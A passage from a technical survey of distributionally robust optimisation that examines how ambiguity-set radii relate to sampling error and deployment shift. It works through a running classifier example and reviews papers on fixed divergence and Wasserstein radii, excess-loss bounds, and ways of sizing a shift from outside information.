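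The closest example, though only a partial one, is *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Xu, Vemuri and colleagues, 2025), which proposes Wasserstein and Kullback-Leibler versions of DPO to deal with shifts in preferences. Its theorems keep the radius fixed and bound the distance between the parameters that robust training finds from n preference pairs and those it would find if P were known. This distance falls at least as fast as n^(−1/4). The result measures how well the sample represents P, but it does not bound the loss for users whose preferences differ.

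The vanishing radius appears in their practical algorithm. The exact Wasserstein problem is too hard to solve for a large language model, so they minimise

average loss + ρ × √( (1/n) Σ ‖∇ℓ(z_i)‖² )

where ∇ℓ(z_i) is the gradient of the loss with respect to the i-th case. They justify the penalty with a theorem by Gao and co-authors, in which ρ is of order 1/√n and the approximation error is of order 1/n. An algorithm meant for shift thus rests on a result for the sampling regime. In the experiments, Xu and colleagues set ρ to fixed values such as 0.005 and 0.01.

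The theorem they cite doesn't control the error at those values, but the penalty may still be reasonable there. For a smooth loss, it is also the leading term of the worst case at any small fixed radius. Their Kullback-Leibler algorithm doesn't use that theorem, and it reweights the preference pairs with a fixed temperature instead of an explicit radius. For both versions, the evidence of protection against shift comes from experiments that evaluate the models on preferences other than those used in training. They do not claim that a sampling certificate bounds the loss after a shift.

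*Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (Sahu and Wells, 2025) reports a convergence rate of order d/n "under preference shift", where d is the number of parameters and n is the sample size. The rate describes the squared error of the estimated parameters, not the loss in deployment, so it does not imply that the harm from a shift disappears as n grows.

Other papers in this area keep the two problems apart:

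- *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) argues that uncertainty about prompts and responses diminishes as data accumulate, but that more data are unlikely to resolve uncertainty about human preferences. It applies robustness only to the preferences.
- *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) draws a total variation ball of radius ρ around the source distribution to allow for changes in prompts.
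- *TPO* (2026) models shift at three levels and, within each group of data, treats changes in the prompts separately from changes in the preferences, which have a radius of their own.

The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) states more loosely that DRO protects against demographic, linguistic, geographic or temporal shifts in preferences. It then defines a ball around the empirical distribution with any radius ρ ≥ 0, but at ρ = 0 the method is ordinary DPO, which has no such protection. The survey does add that the ambiguity set as a whole defines which shifts the method protects against, and that robustness to those shifts is not robustness to all shifts.

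These few papers, all from one application, show that a paper can cite shift as a reason to use DRO and then prove theorems about estimation from P, without stating the false inference. Readers who want a guarantee for deployment have to notice for themselves that the theorems don't provide one. Such a small sample can't show how common the misreading is among researchers or the people who use their methods.

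## Radii sized for a change of fixed size

A guarantee for deployment has to start from a different quantity. For a decision θ and a fixed distance δ, the worst loss near P is

V_δ(θ, P) = sup { E_R[ℓ(θ, Z)] : D(R, P) ≤ δ }

By definition, this bounds the expected loss under any deployment distribution Q within δ of P, and it does not depend on the sample.

### Sampling error returns as a separate term

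Since P is unknown, the analyst estimates V_δ(θ, P) with V_δ(θ, P̂n), the worst loss over a ball of fixed radius around the sample. This estimate can be too low.

For divergence balls, the estimate works even though, with continuous records, the ball around P̂n contains neither P nor Q. Suppose Q has likelihood ratio h(z) relative to P, and weight each observed case Z_i in proportion to h(Z_i). By the law of large numbers, the weighted average loss approaches E_Q[ℓ], and the divergence of the reweighted sample from P̂n approaches the divergence of Q from P. So with enough data, each Q near P has a corresponding reweighting of the sample with almost the same expected loss.

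In the running example, the deployment distribution has a chi-square divergence of 0.111 (exactly 1/9) from P. Take that as δ. For a classifier with error rate p under P, the worst error rate near P is

p + √( δ p(1 − p) )

which is 12.3% at p = 5%. The team knows p only from its test, where the 95% upper limit was 5.36%. The worst error rate increases with p, so putting 5.36% into the formula gives a 95% upper limit for it, which is 12.9%.

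| Test cases, 5% of them errors | Bound with sampling radius | Fixed radius, estimate | Fixed radius, 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.1% | 12.3% | 14.1% |
| 10,000 | 5.36% | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| 1,000,000 | 5.04% | 12.3% | 12.3% |

More data removes the allowance for sampling error but not the allowance for shift. The fixed radius also magnifies sampling error, because the ball puts extra weight on the cases that are rare in the sample. At p = 5%, misestimating the error rate by 0.1 percentage points changes the worst case by about 0.17 points.

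### Protecting subpopulations

Duchi and Namkoong (2018) developed the main theory of fixed divergence radii in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*. They keep the radius fixed because they want robustness to shift. They use "uniform performance" to mean low loss on nearly all kinds of input, including those rare in the training data.

They work with a family of divergences indexed by a number k,

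f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1))

For k = 2 this is ½(t − 1)², so a radius of 0.111 on the chi-square scale used here is 0.056 on theirs. As k approaches 1, the divergence becomes Kullback-Leibler. For k > 1 and radius ρ, the worst loss near P reduces to a search over one number:

min over η of { η + c × ( E_P[ max(ℓ − η, 0)^k\* ] )^(1/k\*) }

where k\* = k/(k − 1) and c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k). Losses below the best η drop out, so protection against shift amounts to controlling the upper tail of the losses under P. The formula also shows what the tail must satisfy. A chi-square ball needs losses with a finite second moment, while a Kullback-Leibler ball needs a finite exponential moment.

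The link to subpopulations is clearest for a set that simply caps the likelihood ratio. Suppose no kind of case becomes more than 1/α times as common as it was under P. Then P can be split as

P = αQ + (1 − α)S

for some other distribution S, which means that Q describes a group making up a share α of the original population. The worst expected loss over all such Q is the average of the worst share α of the losses, the conditional value-at-risk from the earlier simulations.

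In the running example, rare cases become twice as common, so a cap of 2 is enough. Deployment then looks like half of the original population, containing all the rare cases (10% of the population) and some of the common ones (another 40%), so 20% of the cases in that half are rare. The analyst does not need to know which half it is, because even if it contained all the errors, its error rate would be 5/50, or 10%.

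The radius of a chi-square ball does not translate as simply into a group size. Duchi and Namkoong show that the ball's worst case is a worst mixture of tail averages over different group sizes, but they call it challenging to connect the radius to a group size precisely. It is easy, however, to find a radius that covers every group of a given size. A group that makes up a share α of P has a chi-square divergence of 1/α − 1 from P, so a ball of radius 0.111 contains every group of at least 90% of the population. To contain every group of at least half the population, the radius would have to be 1, and the worst error rate would be 26.8% instead of the 10% that the cap gives. The rate is higher because the ball also contains distributions that put much more weight on the errors.

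A fixed radius changes which decision DRO approaches. Suppose we estimate a single value under squared loss, and the data come from two groups, 90% centred at 0 and 10% centred at 10. ERM approaches the overall mean, 1. Duchi and Namkoong prove that, as α goes to zero, the estimate that minimises the worst-group loss approaches the point that minimises the larger of the two groups' losses, here 5. The method does not use the group labels.

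A fixed radius does not always change the optimal decision. If, for every threshold, the same decision is the least likely to have a loss above it, that decision is optimal for every f-divergence and every radius. This holds for linear regression with a correct model and symmetric, single-peaked noise. A fixed radius then does not worsen the decision in the limit of infinite data, although the estimate from a finite sample may be noisier than least squares.

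### When convergence is slower than 1/√n

For losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong bound the gap between the worst loss near P̂n and the worst loss near P. Up to logarithmic factors, the gap is at most of order

n^(−1/max(k\*, 2))

The same rate, with an extra allowance for the complexity of the model, limits how far the DRO decision's worst loss near P can exceed the lowest worst loss that any decision achieves.

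| k | k\* | Rate | Error bound after 100 times the data, as a share of the old one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 or more | 2 or less | n^(−1/2) | 0.10 |
| 1.5 | 3 | n^(−1/3) | 0.22 |
| 1.25 | 5 | n^(−1/5) | 0.40 |
| 1.1 | 11 | n^(−1/11) | 0.66 |

The dimension of a case plays no part in these rates, unlike in the Wasserstein containment radius. What slows convergence is how much a ball can inflate rare events. Suppose the loss is M with a small probability p and 0 otherwise. Raising that probability to q costs a divergence of about p(q/p)^k / (k(k − 1)), so a ball of radius ρ allows

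q ≈ (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) × p^(1/k\*)

Now let p = 1/n. A sample of n cases misses the event with probability of about 37%, and the data then look just as they would if the event were impossible. But the event adds an amount of order n^(−1/k\*) to the worst loss near P, so no method of analysing the sample can rule out an error of that order. Duchi and Namkoong use this idea to prove lower bounds that match their upper bounds in n, apart from logarithms, both for estimating the worst loss and for choosing a decision.

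With 10,000 cases and the corresponding radius of 0.056, an event of probability 1 in 10,000 can become 34 times as common when k = 2 and 64 times as common when k = 1.5. With a smaller k, the ball protects against more distributions, and the protection depends more on events that the sample may not contain.

The slow rates are for the worst P at each sample size. For a single fixed P, Duchi and Namkoong show that the parameters of the DRO decision converge at the usual 1/√n rate and are asymptotically normal, even for k below 2. This requires enough finite moments, smoothness and a unique optimum. The results are compatible because the lower bound uses a different P at each n, with an event just rare enough that a sample of size n may not include it.

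The upper bound is also too loose to serve as a margin. In the running example, its constants give an error of up to 11.3 at 95% confidence, even though the loss can't exceed 1. The actual standard error of the fixed-radius estimate is 0.0037.

### Fixed Wasserstein radii

For Wasserstein balls, the question is how much of a fixed radius the sampling error uses up. Azizian, Iutzeler and Malick, in *Exact Generalization Guarantees for (Regularized) Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Models*, give an answer that avoids the slow rate n^(−1/d). They use an order-2 distance, which they define with half the squared length of each move. For a ball of radius ρ around P̂n, they prove that with probability at least 1 − β, the worst loss over the ball is at least E_Q[ℓ] for every loss in the class and every Q with

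W₂²(P, Q) ≤ ρ(ρ − ρ_n)

where ρ_n is of order 1/√n. If ρ = 0.1 and ρ_n = 0.02, the certificate covers every shift of up to √(0.1 × 0.08) = 0.089, so sampling error costs about a tenth of the radius. To cover a shift of 0.05 with the same ρ_n, the analyst needs ρ = 0.061. As n grows, the required radius falls to 0.05 and stops there.

Their proof does not place P or Q in the ball around P̂n. It starts from the dual form of the worst loss,

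min over λ ≥ 0 of { λρ² + average over cases of φ_λ(Z) }

where φ_λ(Z) is the highest value of the loss that a case can reach when each move costs λ times half its squared length. The sample enters only through the average of φ_λ. If the best λ stays above some positive level, the sampling error in that average is at most λ times a small number, and this can be absorbed into the term λρ² by reducing ρ². Sampling error therefore acts like a slightly smaller ball around P. Most of the work goes into showing that the best λ is at least of order 1/ρ, which makes the reduction ρρ_n.

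Azizian and colleagues also prove the reverse inequality, that the worst loss over the ball around P̂n is at most the worst loss around P with ρ² enlarged to ρ(ρ + ρ_n). The certificate is therefore neither much larger nor much smaller than the quantity it estimates, and the two are equal in the limit.

The theorem assumes that cases come from a bounded, convex set and that losses are twice differentiable with well-behaved derivatives. Logistic regression meets these assumptions if its parameters stay in a bounded set away from zero, but the error count in the running example does not, and neither do neural networks with kinked activation functions. The radius also cannot exceed roughly half the critical radius at which some certificate reaches its maximum. If an analyst expects a very large shift, the theorem may not apply at the radius required.

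### From a bound on the loss to a better decision

All these results bound the loss after a shift, but they do not establish that the DRO decision does better after the shift than the ERM decision would. Iyengar, Lam and Wang (2022) make this objection to the usual case for DRO in *Hedging Complexity in Generalization via a Parametric Distributionally Robust Optimization Framework*. A worst-case guarantee bounds the objective, but comparing methods requires the excess loss, which is the loss beyond that of the best decision for Q.

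For the two delivery routes, a chi-square radius fixed at 0.111 gives worst-case averages of 2.2 + 0.33 = 2.53 hours for the steady route and 2 + 1.33 = 3.33 hours for the variable one. DRO therefore picks the steady route, however many past deliveries the firm has recorded. If traffic next year is the same as last year, the steady route takes an average of 0.2 hours longer per delivery than the variable one, though the certificate of 2.53 hours is still correct.

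Zeng and Lam do bound the excess loss. Let L_Q be the steepest slope of the loss for the decision that is best under Q. If the radius covers both the shift and the containment radius r_n, then with probability at least 1 − β the excess loss of the DRO decision under Q is at most

2 L_Q ( W(P, Q) + r_n )

The factor of 2 appears because two members of a ball can be up to twice the radius apart. The bound does not involve the other available decisions. The usual analysis of ERM has to allow for any decision the sample might select, so its shift term, following their decomposition, is (L_max + L_Q) W(P, Q), where L_max is the steepest slope for any decision. With L_Q = 1, L_max = 10 and a shift of 0.05, the shift term is 0.55 for ERM and 0.10 for DRO.

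This compares upper bounds, and ERM may do far better than its bound. The DRO bound also includes the slowly shrinking term r_n, which can outweigh DRO's advantage in high dimensions. Zeng and Lam's theorem for maximum mean discrepancy avoids this term but requires the loss of the best decision to belong to the family of smooth functions that defines the distance.

Neither bound lets the analyst see what happens when the radius is too small or too large. Li and colleagues, in their 2026 paper on learning under distributional shifts, supply this. Let θ_P be the best decision under P, and let J_P and J_Q be the lowest expected losses that any decision achieves under P and Q. For bounded cases and losses whose slope is at most L, the excess loss of the DRO decision under Q is, with high probability, at most

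L × (distance from Q to the ball of radius ρ around P) + Λ_ρ + (J_P − J_Q) + statistical error

The distance term is the part of the shift that the ball doesn't cover. It equals max(W(P, Q) − ρ, 0), because when the shift is larger than ρ, some mixture of P and Q lies on the edge of the ball at distance W(P, Q) − ρ from Q. The term is zero once ρ reaches the size of the shift.

The penalty Λ_ρ is the worst loss of θ_P over the ball minus its loss under P. It grows with the radius and depends on the worst direction in which the distribution could move, even if the actual shift is harmless.

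The gap J_P − J_Q measures how much harder P is than the deployment environment Q. If even the best decision does worse in deployment than under P, the gap is negative and lowers the bound, because excess loss includes only the loss that a better decision could have avoided. The choice of radius doesn't affect the gap. The statistical error falls like 1/√n in every dimension.

For ERM, the corresponding bound is

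L × W(P, Q) + (J_P − J_Q) + statistical error

so DRO replaces the full distance with the uncovered distance and pays Λ_ρ for doing so. Whether this is a good trade depends on how steep the loss of θ_P is. Suppose L = 1, the shift is 0.3, and the loss of θ_P has a slope of at most 0.4, so that Λ_ρ is at most 0.4ρ.

| Radius | Uncovered distance × L | Largest possible penalty | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
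| 0 (ERM) | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.90 | 0 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The bound is lowest when the radius matches the shift, and it is worse than the bound for ERM when the radius is above 0.75. If the loss of θ_P is as steep as any other decision's, the penalty can cancel the whole gain.

Li and colleagues give an example in which that happens. The decision x lies between 0 and 1, the loss is |1 − xz|, and z always equals 1 in training. ERM chooses x = 1, and its excess loss equals its bound for every Q, so the bound's dependence on the full distance can't be improved for ERM in general. But DRO also chooses x = 1 at every radius below 1. If z is always 1.5 in deployment, both methods lose 0.5, while the best decision loses nothing. The DRO bound is 0.5 at any radius up to 0.5 and rises after that. From a radius of 1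 upwards, DRO chooses x = 0, which makes the loss independent of z. In this problem, a ball that contains the deployment distribution gives a valid certificate but no better decision than ERM.

### What the protection costs in the running example

The certificate for a given shift also depends on which other distributions the ambiguity set contains. The three sets below all include the deployment distribution, in which rare cases rise from 10% to 20% and the classifier's actual error rate is 7%. The last column adds a 95% allowance for sampling error, calculated for a test of 10,000 cases that match P exactly.

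| Set | Worst error rate | With sampling allowance |
|---|---|---|
| Chi-square ball of radius 0.111 | 12.3% | 12.9% |
| Likelihood ratio of at most 2 | 10% | 10.7% |
| Share of rare cases of at most 20%, nothing else changed | 7% | 7.5% |

The chi-square ball is the smallest that contains the shift, yet its certificate is more than five percentage points above the actual error rate. The worst-case distribution in the ball weights every error by about 2.45 and every correct case by about 0.92. Rare cases make up only 12.8% of that distribution, but the error rate is 7.6% on common cases and 44% on rare ones. The team wanted protection against a change in the mix of common and rare cases, but most of the margin protects against the classifier getting worse within each group.

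Kullback-Leibler divergence gives nearly the same worst-case error rate, 12.7%, for the smallest ball that contains the shift. All smooth divergences agreed to first order for sampling radii, but the choice of divergence matters more here because the likelihood ratios are no longer close to 1.

With a cap of 2 on the likelihood ratio, the error rate can at most double, to 10%. The capped set and the chi-square ball each contain distributions that the other excludes. The capped set includes every half of the population, at a chi-square divergence of 1, which is nine times the ball's radius. It excludes the distributions in the ball that count the errors 2.45 times, which produce the ball's worst case for this loss.

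Only the share of rare cases can vary in the third set, and the set's worst member is the deployment distribution itself, so the bound has no slack for any other change. If that share stays at its original value but the error rate on rare cases rises from 23% to 45%, the overall error becomes 7.2%, above the certificate of 7%. The chi-square ball and the ratio cap both contain that change, so their certificates still hold.

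To use the narrower set, the team must also tell rare cases from common ones and assume that the error rate within each group stays fixed. The other two sets require only the total number of errors.

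## Where the size of a deployment shift can be learned

Every guarantee for a fixed radius depends on a distance δ between P and Q that someone has to supply. The n cases are drawn from P, so on their own they provide no information about δ.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose the team in the running example has a rule that turns its 10,000 test cases into a shift radius. In one possible world, the deployment distribution Q equals P. In another, the share of rare cases doubles to 20%, which puts Q at a chi-square divergence of 0.111 from P. The test cases come from P in both worlds, so the rule's radius has the same distribution in both. To cover the second world with 95% confidence, the rule must give a radius of at least 0.111 in 95% of samples. It then does the same in the first world, where a radius of 0 would be enough.

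More extreme worlds are also possible. The divergence is 9 if deployment consists only of rare cases, and 19 if it consists only of cases that the classifier gets wrong. A rule that covers all such worlds with 95% confidence has to give a certificate of 100% in at least 95% of samples from P, however large the samples are.

Sutter, Krause and Kuhn (2021), in *Robust Generalization despite Distribution Shift via Minimum Discriminating Information*, state without proof that learning from training data is hopeless "in general" under an "arbitrary and unknown" shift. Their claim does not apply if the analyst knows something about the shift or can restrict its form, so every method for sizing a shift radius adds information or assumptions about Q.

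### Known averages in the deployment population

Sutter and colleagues assume that the analyst knows some averages under Q. In one of their examples, elderly men are over-represented in a heart-disease study, but the analyst knows that the average age in the general population lies between 40 and 45. Many distributions have an average age in that range, so Sutter and colleagues take Q to be the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from P, following the principle of minimum discriminating information. They estimate Q by reweighting the sample with an exponential function of the variables whose averages the analyst knows.

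Suppose the team learns that between 20% and 25% of next year's cases will be rare. The distribution closest to P has exactly 20%, with the cases inside each group unchanged, so the reweighted error rate is 7%. A Kullback-Leibler ball of radius r around the reweighted sample then allows for sampling error. For the four kinds of case in the example, the certificate is too low with probability at most

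(n + 1)⁴ × e^(−rn)

For 95% confidence with 10,000 cases, r is 0.0040 and the certificate is 9.5%. With a million cases, r is 0.00006 and the certificate is 7.3%. Here r accounts for sampling error, and the shift affects only the centre of the ball.

The data determine the weights and the error rates. The averages, and the rule that picks one distribution among those that match them, come from outside the data. That rule favours small shifts. If 25% of cases turn out to be rare, which is also consistent with what the team learned, the error rate is 8%, above the certified 7.3%.

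Sutter and colleagues cite a limit theorem in support of the rule. If a large sample from P happens to have averages in the known range, its cases approximately follow the closest distribution. But the theorem applies only when the averages fall in that range by chance in data drawn from P. A deployment shift has other causes and need not produce the closest distribution.

They also prove that any Q with a likelihood ratio relative to P is the closest distribution for a suitable choice of variable. The variable is the logarithm of this ratio, so the analyst must already know the shift to choose it. This is possible in off-policy evaluation, which uses records made under one decision rule to predict costs under another. An analyst who knows both rules and how the system responds to actions can compute the ratio.

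### The smallest group to protect

A user who knows nothing about next year's population can still say how small a group the model must serve well. In *Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift*, Subbaswamy, Adams and Saria (2021) ask the user for a share of the population, a list of variables whose distribution may change, and a list of variables whose distribution must stay fixed. Their method finds the group of that share with the highest average loss. It may select cases only by the variables on these two lists, and the fixed variables must have the same distribution in the group as in the whole population.

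When no variables are fixed, this is the likelihood-ratio cap described earlier, applied to the changeable variables. The logarithm of the cap is the radius of a ball whose divergence is the logarithm of the largest likelihood ratio.

In the running example, the worst half has the 10% error rate found earlier if the selection may depend on anything, including whether the classifier was right. If it may depend only on whether a case is rare, the error rate is 7% for the worst half, 13% for the worst fifth, and 23% for the worst tenth.

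These error rates come from the data, but the user supplies the share and the lists. The user may have a good reason for a particular share, such as a duty to serve every group that makes up at least a tenth of the population. The certificate then covers each of those groups, but next year's population could still be more unusual than any of them.

A share that sounds moderate can also admit absurd shifts. In a laboratory-testing example from *Evaluating Robustness to Dataset Shift via Parametric Robustness Sets* (2022), the worst 20% of cases correspond to a policy of testing every healthy patient and no sick ones. Some realistic shifts, however, aren't included at any share. Subbaswamy and colleagues point out that data from an emergency department can't show how a model will perform in intensive care, where some events occur that are never seen in an emergency department.

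### Variation within one dataset

Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Validation*, use the data to turn a minimum group size into a radius. They work with prediction sets, such as a list of labels that should include the correct one in 95% of cases. Their procedure has three steps:

1. Draw many random directions in the space of inputs. For each direction, find the band of inputs in which the prediction sets fail most often, among bands that hold at least a chosen share of the cases.
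2. Enlarge the prediction sets until they reach the required coverage even in the worst band, for most directions.
3. Take as the radius the size of the largest f-divergence ball over which the enlarged sets still have that coverage.

They reason that future data could shift at least as much as the parts of the present data differ from each other.

The same steps apply to the error rate in the running example. Suppose some measurement separates rare cases from common ones. If a band must hold at least half the cases, the worst band has an error rate of 7%, and the chi-square ball with the same worst-case error rate has a radius of 0.0084. If a band may hold as few as a tenth of the cases, the worst band contains only rare cases. Its error rate is 23%, and the radius is 0.68, 81 times as large. Both calculations use the same sample, so the difference comes entirely from the user's choice of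 minimum band size.

The smaller radius covers a doubling of rare cases, even though the divergence of Q from P is 0.111, because Cauchois and colleagues need the radius to cover only the change in the distribution of a score. Here the score records whether the classifier was wrong, and the divergence between its two distributions is 0.0084.

The coverage guarantee of Cauchois and colleagues holds if the true divergence is no larger than the radius, and they bound how far coverage can fall if it is larger. But all the bands come from the same sample from P, so by the two-worlds argument we can't use them to learn what Q will be. Cauchois and colleagues describe their method for estimating plausible shifts as "still heuristic".

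Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2022), in *Calibrated inference*, instead compare several estimates of the same quantity. They assume that the data come from a randomly perturbed version of the distribution of interest, because many small flaws in data collection raise some probabilities and lower others with no preferred direction. Under this model, the perturbation multiplies the variance of every sample average by the same unknown factor F. If several uncorrelated estimates each have variance σ²/n from sampling alone, then

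F ≈ n × (variance between the estimates) / σ²

For example, let n = 10,000 and σ = 1, so that each estimate has a standard error of 0.01. If five regressions that should agree give estimates with a standard deviation of 0.03, F is about 9. Confidence intervals then have to be three times as wide, and somewhat wider still because F is estimated from only five numbers.

This approach seems to extract the size of a shift from a single sample. It can do so because Jeong and Rothenhäusler assume that all the estimates would agree under the distribution of interest. Any disagreement beyond sampling error is then evidence that the data come from a different distribution. The assumption needs a scientific justification, and comparing the estimates would not reveal a flaw that pushed them all in the same direction.

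They also assume that the perturbation is of order 1/√n, so their intervals shrink as data accumulate. They expect the method to be useful for constant-size perturbations too, but don't analyse that case.

### Past sites and periods

Records from several sites or years contain shifts that actually happened. Shifts can be large even when people try to avoid them. Cauchois and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers followed the original procedures to build new test sets for two standard image-recognition benchmarks. Published models had error rates 50% to 100% higher on the new test sets than on the originals.

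Suppose the team has measured k past shifts, such as the divergence between each year's cases and those of the year before. If the next shift is exchangeable with them, meaning that every ordering of the k + 1 shifts is equally likely, it exceeds the largest past shift with probability at most 1/(k + 1). The largest of 19 past shifts is therefore a 95% upper bound on the next one, and the largest of four is an 80% bound. Measuring shifts over more years or sites raises this confidence level, while collecting more cases per year only makes each measured shift more accurate.

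Exchangeability is a precise form of the assumption that future shifts resemble past ones. It replaces an assumption about the size of the next shift. It may be easier to defend, but past data can't confirm that it will hold in the coming year. A new competitor, for instance, could cause a shift unlike any before.

In experiments from *Learning the Center and Radius of Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, two types of ambiguity ball missed their 95% containment target when conditions differed from those used for calibration. Of the 4,000 test tasks, a quarter resembled the earlier ones, half came from regions not seen before, and the rest had a deliberately wrong prediction model. By a numerical approximation, a ball centred on a neural network's prediction for each task contained the true distribution in 70% of tasks, and a ball around the pooled data did so in 89%.

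The radius can also be updated as observations arrive. In a sequence of 1,500 time points with one abrupt change, two updating rules enlarged the radius after the change and reduced it as conditions settled. Both reached about 95% coverage over the whole sequence, but one took 123 observations to recover after the change and the other took 292. Coverage can therefore be close to the target overall despite a run of failures after a shift, when protection is most needed.

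In *Learning Predictive Ambiguity Sets for Decision-Focused Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Guo (2026) learns a daily radius from past errors in forecasting the returns of 20 American shares. The radius was meant to exceed the next day's error 90% of the time, but it did so on about 76% of 515 later days. Guo attributes the shortfall to a penalty on large radii and to tuning for investment performance, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much the market changed. These percentages also concern the error in a single day's outcome, not a distance between two distributions.

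Data from past sites can also show how the observable part of a shift relates to the part that can't yet be observed. Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examine this relationship using 680 studies from two projects in which 65 sites repeated the same social-science experiments. For each pair of sites, they build a prediction interval from all the data at the first site but only the participants' characteristics, such as age and education, at the second. They then check whether the interval contains the second site's actual result.

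Intervals that ignore shift contain the result too rarely. Intervals that correct only for differences in participants' characteristics have the same problem, because the relationship between those characteristics and outcomes also differs between sites. The change in this relationship can't be observed until the outcomes are known, but on a standardised scale it was usually smaller than the change in characteristics. Intervals based on this pattern had the intended coverage and were much shorter than worst-case intervals.

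With this approach, the analyst measures the size of the observed change from the data and assumes that the unobserved one is no larger. Jin and colleagues limit the claim to settings like theirs, where sites tried to copy the same design and differed for many small reasons. They warn that it may fail if, for example, one study recruits university students and the next only middle-aged people.

### Some data from the deployment distribution

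Unlabelled deployment cases can reduce how much a team has to assume. Suppose the team collects 1,000 unlabelled cases in deployment and finds that 200 are rare. With 95% confidence, the share of rare cases is at most 22.1%. If the classifier still makes errors on 3% of common cases and 23% of rare ones, its overall error rate is at most 7.4%. The team no longer has to assume the share of rare cases, but it still has to assume that the error rate within each group has not changed.

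With labeled deployment cases, the team doesn't need that assumption either. If it labels 200 cases and finds 14 errors, it can put an upper limit of about 10% on the deployment error rate without using the original test.

Zhou, Cucuzzella and Zhu (2026), in *Calibrating Ambiguity Set via Diagnostic Transport for Distributionally Robust Optimization*, use labelled data to correct an existing model that predicts a whole distribution, such as the likely length of a power outage. The new outcomes show where the model assigns too much or too little probability. From these errors, they estimate a map that moves predicted outcomes to better values, and they apply the map to every distribution in a Wasserstein ball around the prediction. If outcomes lie between a and b, the resulting set contains the true distribution with probability at least 1 − β when the original ball has radius

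(b − a) × ( e_n + √( log(4/β) / (2m) ) )

Here e_n is a high-probability bound on the error in estimating the correction from n new outcomes, and m is the number of scenarios simulated from the original model. With outages of up to 48 hours and e_n = 0.05, the first term adds 2.4 hours, and it shrinks as new outcomes accumulate. With β = 5% and m = 10,000, the second term adds 0.7 hours, which the analyst can reduce by drawing more scenarios.

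Zhou and colleagues assume that the new outcomes are independent draws from Q, the distribution of interest. The radius is therefore a sampling radius for Q instead of P, and its formula contains no distance between the old distribution, P, and the new one.

In their application to a utility in Indianapolis, the outcomes have to come from the past, so each month they tune the radius on the preceding 12 months. This radius suits the coming month only if that month resembles the previous year, so the tuning again relies on the assumption about past and future shifts.

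### Several imperfect sources

An analyst with no data from the deployment distribution may have several samples that are close to it in different ways. Şen, Selvi and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Data Fusion in Distributionally Robust Optimization*, draw a ball around each source and keep only the distributions that lie in every ball. A small hospital might draw one ball around its own few records and another around the many records of a large medical centre. Exact solutions become impractical with many sources, so the researchers derive upper bounds on the worst case that are easier to compute.

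The intersection can be much smaller than any one ball, but the analyst has to supply, for each source, a radius that reflects its distance from the target. The data can show that some radii are too small. If two depots' delivery distributions are 0.4 km apart, the triangle inequality implies that no distribution lies within 0.15 km of both, so an analyst who assumed 0.15 km for each must increase at least one radius. Radii large enough for the balls to intersect may still be too small, because the target may be far from both depots.

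One alternative that Şen and colleagues review, proposed by Han in 2026, is a single ball that encloses all the source distributions, so the data determine both its centre and its radius. An analyst who relies on this ball has to assume that the target is no more unusual than the sources.

*Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) covers classification when the analyst has an estimate of the target's input distribution but no target labels. Its method assumes that labels depend on inputs in the target as they do in some mixture of the sources. The analyst chooses two radii that set the size of the ambiguity set, one of which is for uncertainty about the inputs.

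### Shifts with a known mechanism

Sometimes the analyst knows what will cause the shift and can bound its size without records of past shifts. For example, if moving a depot adds at most 0.3 km to any delivery and changes nothing else, the order-1 Wasserstein distance between the old and new distributions is at most 0.3 km.

Micheli, Tsiamis and Lygeros (2024) derive such a radius in *Data-Driven Distributionally Robust System Level Synthesis*. It applies to controlling a machine or process whose next state depends on its current state, the control input and a random disturbance. Changing the controller changes the distribution of states and inputs, so the decision itself causes a shift. System level synthesis is a design method that directly chooses how disturbances affect future states and inputs.

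The analyst has an approximate model of the system, with an upper limit e on its error, and N recorded trajectories. Let S measure how strongly the new controller lets disturbances spread, and let γ be a number below 1 but above e × S. A valid radius is then

( γG + κS ) / (1 − γ)

where G is the average distance between the trajectories that the model predicts for the new controller and those recorded earlier, and κ is a Wasserstein containment radius for the disturbances.

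The term with κ covers sampling error and shrinks as N grows, although very slowly for long trajectories. The term with G covers the model's error, which more trajectories don't remove. When γ = 0.1 and G = 2, for example, this term contributes 0.22. A controller that keeps the system close to its recorded behaviour has a smaller G and therefore a smaller radius.

The data determine G, but the limit e on the model's error is an assumption unless the analyst estimates it from further data. Micheli and colleagues also assume that the disturbances have the same distribution in use as in the records, so a windier year than those on record could invalidate the radius even if e is correct.

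### The certificate at every radius

If none of these sources is available, or if people disagree about the assumptions, the analyst can leave the radius unspecified and report the certificate as a function of it. This would be useful for a problem Li and colleagues describe, in which stock must be allocated across a network when demand will rise by an unknown amount.

In the running example, the certificate for a chi-square ball of radius r is 5% + √(0.0475 r). If the user can tolerate an error rate of τ, the curve reaches it at

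r = (τ − 5%)² / 0.0475

A tolerance of 7% gives the radius of 0.0084 found earlier. The same can be done for other ambiguity sets. The table does not account for sampling error.

| Tolerated error rate | Chi-square radius | Cap on the likelihood ratio | Share of rare cases, nothing else changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.0021 | 1.2 | 15% |
| 7% | 0.0084 | 1.4 | 20% |
| 10% | 0.053 | 2 | 35% |
| 15% | 0.21 | 3 | 60% |

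Replacing 5% with the 95% upper limit of 5.36%, as before, allows for sampling error and raises the whole curve. The error rate under P is the only unknown in the formula, so the raised curve is valid at all radii simultaneously with 95% confidence. The team can therefore choose a tolerance after seeing the curve without reducing that confidence. For a tolerance of 7%, the crossing radius falls from 0.0084 to 0.0053.

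Every distribution inside the crossing radius keeps the error rate within the tolerance. Some distributions outside it push the error rate above the tolerance, but the actual deployment distribution may not be one of them. For instance, doubling the share of rare cases gives a distribution well outside the crossing radius for a 7% tolerance, but its error rate still meets that tolerance.

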